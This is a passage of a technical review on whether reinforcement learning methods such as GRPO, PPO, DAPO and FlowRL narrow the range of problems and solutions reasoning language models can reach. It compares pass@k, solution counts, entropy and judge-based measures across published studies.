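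The improvement on those retained questions can be large. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL version 1 succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and its starting model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

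Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, giving it 256 attempts at each problem. On a set of olympiad problems, the model at step 30 solved 13 that it couldn't solve before training and failed 22 that it could. By step 300 those counts were 5 and 61, so it had also lost some of its early gains.

### Losses that begin in supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate worked solutions, and this earlier training can also lower pass@k. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over about 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems, and sampled 100 responses per test problem at points during training. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. Gemma's responses to each problem became more alike in their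 final answers and in the arithmetic operations they used.

They then trained several of the Qwen checkpoints further with PPO. Pass@1 rose again, but pass@k for larger k did not return to its earlier peak and in some cases fell again. A workshop version, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, says more strongly that pass@k "fails to recover with reinforcement learning".

A developer who compares a finished reasoning model with the original pretrained model may blame PPO or GRPO for losses that happened earlier in training. Earlier training does not explain the losses under GRPO in the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, which had no supervised stage, or in those of Wu and colleagues, which compare each model with the checkpoint where its reinforcement learning began.

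Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, either. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DAPO. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva, the fine-tuned model solved 28 questions that the original model had not and failed 18 that the original had solved. The DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34, but it was more accurate on the first attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. The two studies differ in models, data and number of passes, any of which might explain why fine-tuning hurt in one and helped in the other.

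Dang and colleagues repaired most of the loss by averaging the weights of an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint. The averaged model had high pass@1 and pass@k, and GRPO reached a higher pass@1 from it with less data than from either kind of checkpoint alone. What reinforcement learning can achieve evidently depends on how much variety the earlier training stages preserve.

### Counting only sound reasoning

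All these counts give credit for a correct final answer, however the model reached it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this flatters base models, which often arrive at a right answer by faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

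The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model that the DAPO recipe produced from it, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as usual. By the stricter measure, which also requires sound reasoning, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

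The other three benchmarks gave less support. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model also soon found sound solutions, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematical with whole-number answers, were too different from Minerva's.

The judge is a weak point, though some of its errors would work against the result. If it sometimes accepted bad reasoning, the base model would benefit most, because it produces more bad reasoning and has 1,024 chances to have a response accepted. It would be more worrying if the judge rejected sound but abbreviated reasoning, because base models may write less complete solutions. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They also found the same pattern under three rules for combining the judge's verdicts, including one that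 accepts a response if any verdict is favourable.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are very small, and the AIME check used a smaller model than Wen and colleagues did, so both findings can be right. Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

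Wen and colleagues also explain why GRPO should favour sound reasoning although it rewards only answers. If half of all responses use sound reasoning, and sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%, the mean reward is 0.575. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is then +0.375 for sound responses and −0.375 for unsound ones. But an unsound response with the right answer still gets +0.425, and in their training run many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps. The argument also applies equally to all sound solutions, so it gives no reason to expect GRPO to preserve rare ones.

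### Training that reaches new problems

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to show that training can do more than sharpen what a model already does. Its developers at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They used GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, dynamic sampling, a KL penalty and a reference model that they periodically replaced with the current policy. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

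The counts by Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, support both halves of that report. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 questions that version 2 newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that training helps most where the starting model is weak. But version 2 also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. Overall, it gained 12 more questions than version 1 and lost 12 more, so both versions had a net loss of 127.

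Researchers also disagree about AceReason-Nemotron. Wen and colleagues report that its developers found statistically significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024, especially on recent programming problems. But both versions in the table above lost more questions than they gained. Different benchmarks could explain the conflicting results.

The newest examples are smaller but cleaner. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), plain GRPO raised pass@256 on 90 AIME problems from 57.8% to 60.0%, or by two problems, for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and by 3.9 points for a smaller model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models, while the paper's own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, that method first showed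 the model about 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the gains and the losses. GRPO learns nothing from silent groups, so it learns only from prompts that the model has just solved at least once. If one response in eight is correct and the true success rate is also one in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Training on that prompt can still improve pass@1, but it has practically no room to improve pass@256. It can also harm performance on other prompts through the shared weights.

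In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the harm came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved.

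Updating the model only on prompts where all eight responses were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The experiment used a method that penalises wrong responses even when the group contains no correct one. GRPO could not do this, because it assigns zero advantage to every response in such a group.

Some apparent gains are noise. Suppose a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem before training and succeeds once in 256 attempts afterwards. Even if training had changed nothing, a single success would come after training 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model must go from no successes to at least five, or from at least five to none for a loss, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

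### Guesses, sampling settings and lost methods

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts and a 23% chance within 256. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model that spreads its wrong answers widely will get some problems right by luck. Training reduces that spread. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of ProRL's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, although its uncertainty about individual tokens rose slightly. Part of a fall in pass@k on such benchmarks may therefore come from fewer lucky guesses.

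Sampling settings can also hide a solution that the model still has. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens that together reach 95%. Suppose the first word of a response to the seating problem decides between A and B, and the model gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the temperature applies first, as is usual, they become 91% and 9%, and top-p keeps both. If training shifts the original probabilities to 90% and 10%, the temperature changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p removes B. The model would then never use B, however many attempts it made, although its probability for B before these settings apply is still 10%.

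Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's at large k. In Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a higher temperature also raised pass@k, but it lowered accuracy on single attempts and never did as well as averaging the weights. Reduced randomness therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

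The most serious limitation is that pass@k on a single problem depends only on the success rate. If training changes the attempts at the seating problem from 40% A and 10% B to 99% A and no B, pass@k rises for every k. The loss of B would show only on a different problem where B is the only way to succeed, such as one with hundreds of guests. Pass@k can also fall when there was never a second solution, as in the maze task.

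### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Both models should face the same problems, which neither has seen in training. The answers should be hard to guess, or a judge should check the reasoning. Both models need the same limit on response length and the same rule for finding the final answer. When Chen and colleagues used a rule that accepted a correct answer in any marked position in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Sampling should not cut off improbable tokens, and each model should run at the temperature that gives it the best score for the k being measured.

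Trained models should be compared with the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, so that losses from supervised fine-tuning are not blamed on reinforcement learning. Several training runs per method would show how much of any difference between methods is due to chance. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report only one run per method.

A comparison of PPO with GRPO would also have to control for how far training has gone, because pass@1 tends to rise and pass@256 to fall as training continues. An algorithm that merely learns more slowly will seem better at preserving rare successes if both stop after the same number of steps. Plotting pass@256 against pass@1 throughout each run would avoid this problem. Yue and colleagues already used the same starting model, dataset and software framework for all six algorithms, so a good first step would be to continue their PPO run to the point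 where GRPO lost 43 problems.

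## Evidence from the solutions themselves

Pass@k can miss the loss of solution B, so some researchers have compared correct responses with one another to see which gain probability in training and how many different solutions remain.

### Which correct proofs gain probability

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so a lucky guess cannot earn a reward. Training made one pass over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On held-out theorems, the trained model clearly beat the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts, but did worse when each had several hundred.

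To find out why, they ranked the attempts at each of 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model. For each rank, they calculated how often training made a correct proof more probable. Correct proofs that were already probable were more likely to become more so, and the least probable ones almost never did. He et al. call this rank bias.

They conclude that the bias probably comes from the optimiser rather than the GRPO objective, though they did not test this by trying a different optimiser. The objective gives all correct proofs in a group the same advantage. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% also takes less probability from other responses than raising a common proof's by 20%, so rare proofs should be easier to reinforce.

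Shared parameters are a more likely cause of this bias than the softmax drift described earlier. Probable proofs tend to resemble each other, so an update that raises the probability of one also raises the others, while an unusual proof gains little from updates to other proofs. Softmax drift does not fully explain the bias because it arises when the model samples frequent solutions more often, and in this comparison the model had sampled every proof. If each proof had its own logit, being sampled once would help a rare proof as much as a common one. The same bias appeared when a small neural network learned to choose among 128 actions, so it is not specific to language.

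The first remedy was to take more gradient steps on each batch. The bias remained, but rare proofs now gained probability too. He et al. suggest this is because the first step pushes the probable proofs past the clipping limit, so later steps act mainly on the rare ones. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds to the 190 a batch already took, and training became unstable with four passes.

The second remedy was to give unlikely correct solutions a larger reward. If correct, the most probable attempt in a group gets 0.75 and the least probable gets almost 1. Wrong attempts still get 0. If more than about 86% of a group is correct, the mean reward exceeds 0.75, and the most probable correct proof gets a negative advantage. On nearly solved theorems, the method therefore makes the most common correct proofs less likely, although He et al. state that correctness still determines whether a proof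 gains or loses probability.

These are the numbers of training theorems that each version solved at least once during its single pass:

| Training | Solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

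The last four versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from falling at large k but hardly raised it above the starting model's. The unlikeliness reward raised pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. With two passes per batch, it also reversed the rank bias.

In a larger run, their full method raised pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's prover, trained from the same starting model with ordinary GRPO, reached 87.5%, so rank bias does not always prevent gains at large k.

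### Counting solutions that can be listed

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 are correct. A program can list every solution, so researchers can calculate what share of them a model finds. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) calculated this share for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained with PPO and for a public series of GRPO checkpoints. They sampled 320 responses per problem, using 150 problems for PPO and 135 for GRPO.

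| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The share of solutions found fell by 67% under PPO and 43% under GRPO. Both figures compare a late checkpoint with an early one, not with the untrained model. Before PPO, fewer than 3% of the model's responses were in the right format, so it found many solutions during the first 50 steps, then stopped finding most of them as training continued.

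Part of the PPO decline comes from 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but never at step 275. It produced no readable answer to any of them at step 275, so formatting may partly explain the loss. The 58 problems that it solved at both checkpoints are better evidence of concentration. Its success rate on them rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, while the share of their solutions that it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. If the solutions had kept their relative frequencies, more correct responses would have included more of them.

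Zhou and Li's result is the clearest evidence that PPO, too, can lose rare solutions. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, PPO left pass@256 on held-out problems unchanged. Both results could be right, because Zhou and Li trained on a single narrow game without a KL penalty and report only one PPO run.

D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extend this approach to five kinds of task, including graph colouring, algebra and short Python programs. Their verifier reports which solution a response used as well as whether it is correct. They measure variety as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions:

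1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. In the seating problem, A and B make up 80% and 20% of the correct responses, so the probability is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. It stays at 0.32 if training removes only the failures, and falls to zero if B disappears.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a method that combines objectives for different numbers of attempts. The variety of the model's solutions, averaged over five runs, fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

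Leading commercial models' correct answers are also highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a set of graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether reinforcement learning caused this, because they don't have access to earlier checkpoints.

### Where the alternatives are lost

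A model could stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To distinguish between these, Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operator, such as "4 ×" or "9 −". They ran early and late checkpoints on the same valid solutions, written by a program, and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to each token.

Under PPO, the average log-probability of a token fell by 4.50 before the first operator and by 0.28 for later tokens, a ratio of 16. Under GRPO, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11. Because the opening is short, the difference is much smaller when summed over all tokens, but the opening still accounts for most of the change under PPO, with a total fall of 8.5 compared with 3.1 for the rest. The biggest fall was at a token that already had a probability of only about 0.02% at the early checkpoint, far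 too low for a choice among three or four numbers, so some of the change may reflect unfamiliar wording.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Zhou and Li wrote the first number and operator for the model and let it continue. At the end of PPO training, supplying this opening raised the share of responses that solved the problem that way from 1.8% to 21.2%. When they supplied the same openings at step 50, the share was 11.3%. The model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. Under GRPO, supplying the opening raised the share from 10.4% to 18.8%.

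Some solutions were harder to recover. The model completed 52.9% of attempts from 28 openings that it had used regularly at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. It completed only 8.7% of attempts from 276 openings that it never chose.

These results match the earlier calculation for the seating problem, in which the word that opens the frequent method crowds out the other.

Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li compared the first calculation in each response. In one problem, a baker plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. SimpleRL, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead. Across six benchmarks, the share of distinct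 calculation sequences fell from 78% to 44%, but pass@64 hardly changed (75.4% and 76.0%). A model can therefore lose much of its variety without a visible effect on pass@k.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, first went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. During the final reinforcement learning stage, its pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while its share of distinct calculation sequences fell only from 79% to 76%.

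### When entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the model's uncertainty about its next token usually falls in training. For a small update to a softmax policy, the change in entropy H at one position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

where Δz(a) is the change in the logit of token a, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. If the update changes each logit by a step size η times the token's advantage, as *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes in its version, this becomes

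ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

Entropy therefore falls when probable tokens have high advantages and rises when rare tokens do. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and an advantage of +0.1, and the only alternative has a probability of 10% and an advantage of −0.9. The covariance is about 0.20, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the entropy from about 0.33 to 0.31. If the signs of the advantages were reversed, entropy would rise by about the same amount. Ordinary gradient ascent also multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability.

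Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive throughout training. This is what one would expect of a competent model, whose probable tokens are usually the right ones. They also fitted a curve to benchmark performance R:

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. By this formula, letting entropy fall from 0.5 to 0.1 improves performance about five times as much as using up the remaining 0.1. Performance cannot exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero.

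The fit describes runs in which nothing was done to control entropy. Both quantities change as training proceeds, so the curve alone cannot show that preserving entropy would improve performance. To test this, they restricted updates to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, either by blocking their gradients (Clip-Cov) or by applying a KL penalty to them (KL-Cov). Average scores over seven benchmarks in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the project's page in the documentation of a training library, were:

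| Model | GRPO | Higher upper clipping limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Later experiments found a weaker link between entropy and performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems when it always chose the most probable token. DAPO had the highest score on that measure (77.2%), but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 (94.0% against 92.6%). With Clip-Cov, the same model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit.

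Chen and colleagues object that the covariance formula does not account for clipping, so it does not predict the fall in entropy that they saw under random rewards. They also cite other researchers' work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests rewarding correct responses and penalising wrong ones separately. Training that only raised the probability of correct responses improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k. Training that only lowered the probability of wrong responses improved pass@k across the whole range of k. The paper's explanation is that a penalty moves probability from a wrong response to the alternatives the model was already more likely to produce, without singling out any one correct response.

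This difference must come from sampling noise, later steps on the same batch, or the way the optimiser scales the updates, because the average gradient cannot explain it. Suppose one run gives correct responses a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and another gives correct responses 0 and wrong ones −1. The rewards differ by a constant, so by the baseline argument both runs have the same average gradient on any prompt.

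Sampling noise is a plausible cause. Once a model solves a prompt every time, the run that learns only from successes keeps reinforcing whichever correct response it samples, so chance can favour one solution, as in the experiment by Lochab and colleagues. The run that learns only from failures stops updating on that prompt.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms part of the finding. Entropy fell rapidly when models trained only on successes and stayed higher when they trained only on failures. But on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, training only on failures matched DAPO's pass@32 without exceeding it. The paper concludes that the advantage of failure-only training is limited to certain models, and that training on either successes or failures alone harms reasoning.

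### New methods or new wording

When researchers can't list the solutions, they need another way to tell whether two responses differ in method or only in wording. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, studied models that reason about images. They used a second model to turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the distance between embeddings. When they trained two Qwen models with GRPO, this distance dropped sharply within the first 20 steps.

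They also examined models that other teams had trained. When asked to count many objects in a picture, these models counted them one by one, while the base model often used a quicker method of elimination. On six mathematics benchmarks, the best of these models, Vision-R1, scored 49.1% with one attempt and 52.8% with four, while the base model scored 40.1% and 56.5%. The single attempt always used the most probable tokens, while the four attempts were sampled randomly, so the improvement from one attempt to four is not due only to the extra attempts.

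MUPO, the proposed remedy, sorts responses into clusters by embedding, computes advantages within each cluster, and rewards correct responses for being far from the other clusters. The model trained with it scored 51.6% with one attempt and 58.8% with four, ahead of the base model and Vision-R1.

Embeddings can reflect style as well as method, so Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to sort responses by their core method. Within each method, the model also separated mathematical variations from changes of notation or presentation.

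ROAM-GRPO is designed to increase the variety of methods a model uses to solve problems. During training, when the model solves a problem reliably, it receives a prompt containing one of its own solutions and a request for a different approach. A smaller judge model checks that the new solution is sound and different, and the model is then trained to imitate both that solution and a short one of the usual kind. Duan and Thomson trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 hard MATH problems. They also tested a delayed version that began with ordinary GRPO.

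On MATH, ROAM-GRPO produced 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO among correct responses and 0.84 more among all responses. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the delayed version produced 0.10 more among correct responses and 0.65 more among all responses. Much of the added variety therefore came from methods that the model could not carry out successfully.

The effect on pass@16 was mixed. These are the best results that each version reached at any checkpoint:

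| Test | GRPO | ROAM-GRPO | Delayed ROAM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@16 | 91.0% | 89.8% | – |
| Omni-MATH, pass@16 | 41.3% | 43.2% | 46.0% |

The delayed version's lead on Omni-MATH is about 19 of 400 problems, and its score fluctuated afterwards. ROAM-GRPO also lost accuracy on single attempts, with a pass@1 on MATH of 55.5% at step 6,000, compared with 69.7% for GRPO.

D'Aliberti and colleagues had more success with a method that stores one correct example of each solution found in training and keeps training the model on all of them equally. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adding this method to MaxRL gave greater variety and a pass@8 score 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's. The method requires extra updates, and it was tested on tasks where a program can recognise every solution. Variety and pass@k can therefore rise together, but more variety seems to help only if the model can also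 complete the additional solutions.

### What each measure can miss

In the seating problem, the same change affects the measures differently. The table compares the model before training with one that no longer fails and one that also no longer produces B. The entropy calculation treats A, B and failure as three outcomes.

| Measure | 40% A, 10% B, 50% wrong | 80% A, 20% B | 100% A |
|---|---|---|---|
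| pass@8 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Different solutions in 8 responses | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Chance that two correct responses differ | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the only change is that the model stops failing, entropy falls by almost half, even though A and B keep their ratio of four to one. That change also raises the number of different solutions, because more of the eight responses are correct. Counting different final answers is even less reliable. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, has only one correct answer, so a model that gets worse can appear more varied.

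Lists of solutions give the firmest evidence, but they exist only for special tasks, and someone must decide which solutions count as different. The share of solutions found can also stay high when some solutions become much rarer. A solution that drops from 10% to 1% of responses still has a 96% chance of appearing in 320 samples. *EliteReplay* (2026) measures the fraction of the starting model's correct strategies that the trained model still finds. This measure has the same weakness when the number of samples is large.

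Judges can be used on ordinary problems, but their counts depend on how finely they divide methods and omit any solution that the model never samples. The variety scores for F-GRPO and FlowRL also come from judges.

The probability of a fixed response avoids that problem, since researchers can calculate it even for text the model would never write. But it can fall when only the wording changes. Long responses are also less probable than short ones because they have more tokens, so some of the rank bias in Lean may be a bias against long proofs.

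D'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether lost solutions would have been useful, which these measures don't measure directly. They collected eight answers to a problem, then removed one option from the task, such as a colour from a graph-colouring problem. Models that had been trained equally on all their known solutions were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

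## Training objectives meant to keep rare solutions

If maximising expected reward makes models lose rare solutions, training with a different objective should prevent this. Several research groups have tried such objectives, and their results help test the explanation. To interpret those results, we need to know which mix of solutions each method would produce at its optimum. In the seating problem, some methods would keep the starting four-to-one ratio of A to B, while others would make A and B equally common.

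### FlowRL's target

FlowRL trains the policy towards a stated distribution over responses. The target takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(κR(y)) / Z.

The constant κ sets the weight of the reward. (Zhu and colleagues call it β, which already stands for the KL coefficient.) The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

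If the policy matches the target, taking logarithms gives, for every response,

log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − κR(y) = 0.

FlowRL squares the left-hand side and trains the policy to minimise the square. This loss, called trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward. Z is a sum over too many responses to compute, so a small second network estimates log Z from the prompt.

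Zhu and colleagues prove that the average gradient of this loss is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the KL divergence between the policy and the target. Written out, that divergence is

KL − κJ + log Z,

where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model and J is the expected reward. The true Z does not depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising J − KL/κ. This is the familiar KL-regularised objective with β = 1/κ. Its optimum gives A and B the same ratio as the reference model does. With κ = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues chose, the target policy would use A 80% of the time and B 20%, and fail about once in three million responses.

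So FlowRL's target is also the optimum of a reward-maximising method with a KL penalty. FlowRL's stated objective differs from that of PPO with a KL penalty only in the strength of the penalty. FlowRL's coefficient is 1/15, or about 0.067, which is somewhat larger than DeepSeekMath's 0.04 and much larger than the 0.001 or zero used in many later recipes.

Zhu and colleagues begin with a simpler target, proportional to e^(κR(y)) alone, which would make all correct texts equally probable. That target would be useless for a language model, because a model that matched it would almost always write wrong texts. With κ = 15, a correct text would be about 3.3 million times as probable as a wrong one, but there are vastly more than 3.3 million wrong texts for every correct one. Including the reference model in the target keeps nonsense improbable, but it also restores the starting ratio of A to B.

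### FlowRL's update in practice

The loss that Zhu and colleagues train with differs from this derivation. It replaces the reward with GRPO's group-normalised advantage A_i and divides the log-probabilities by the response's length |y|. It also multiplies the square by a weight w, the whole response's clipped probability ratio:

w ( log Z + (1/|y|) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − κA_i )².

At the first step on a batch, w is 1 and the update for a response is

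(2/|y|) ( κA_i − log Z − (1/|y|) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] ) ∇log π(y).

Without the last two terms in the bracket, this would be GRPO's update with a larger step. In a half-correct group, κA_i is ±15, while the penalty term would be only 0.05 even if training had made a 1,000-token response e^50 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Dividing by length lowers the effective KL coefficient for such a response from 1/15 to 1/15,000.

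In practice, FlowRL holds the policy to the reference model less tightly than GRPO does with a coefficient of 0.001, so a stronger penalty cannot explain why FlowRL's responses vary more. Correct responses that use A or B still get equal advantages within a group, so the drift towards A should continue.

Dividing by length also changes the target. Suppose a response using method A has 1,000 tokens and one using method B has 500. If failures disappear and the loss reaches zero for both, the policy uses A 85% of the time and B 15%, because the division favours the longer solution.

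FlowRL's variety more plausibly comes from how it treats probability ratios. PPO and GRPO stop the gradient of a token that has passed its clipping limit. FlowRL's weight w limits how much a response counts but never removes its gradient, so training can keep raising the probability of rare tokens. In Park and colleagues' experiments, removing PPO's upper limit raised pass@32. Zhu and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but removing w altogether lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 35.6% to 26.7%.

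### FlowRL, PPO and GRPO on benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the DAPO team's mathematics problems and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on programming problems. For GRPO and FlowRL, they sampled a group of eight answers to each problem. The scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem, except for pass@16 and the Codeforces rating, which measures skill in programming contests.

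| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| AMC 2023, 32B | 28.6% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| AMC 2023, 7B | 30.8% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B | 30.7% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| LiveCodeBench pass@16, 7B | 49.5% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
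| Codeforces rating, 7B | 887 | 1,403 | 1,314 | 1,549 |

FlowRL had the best averages, but on AMC 2023 it scored below both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes, and about 10 points below GRPO on the smaller model. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.9% with PPO and 24.0% with FlowRL. When Zhu and colleagues sampled the smaller model 64 times per problem, at two temperatures, FlowRL still scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than GRPO. More sampling makes the scores more precise but does not show how much they would change in a second training run.

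The choice of settings also favours FlowRL. Zhu and colleagues tried four values of κ and kept the one with the best benchmark average, but ran PPO and GRPO with standard recipes. With κ = 5, FlowRL averaged 31.3%, lower than both PPO and GRPO. A smaller κ pulls the trained model more strongly towards the reference model, so this result is also evidence against the idea that the gains come from staying close to the reference distribution.

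PPO scored 4.9 points higher than GRPO on the larger mathematics model and did better on every programming measure, while GRPO scored half a point higher on the smaller mathematics model. Much of the 4.9-point gap comes from the Minerva benchmark, where GRPO lowered the score from 27.0% to 19.0% and PPO raised it to 28.8%. A single bad run on that benchmark could explain this, so the results don't show which algorithm is better in general.

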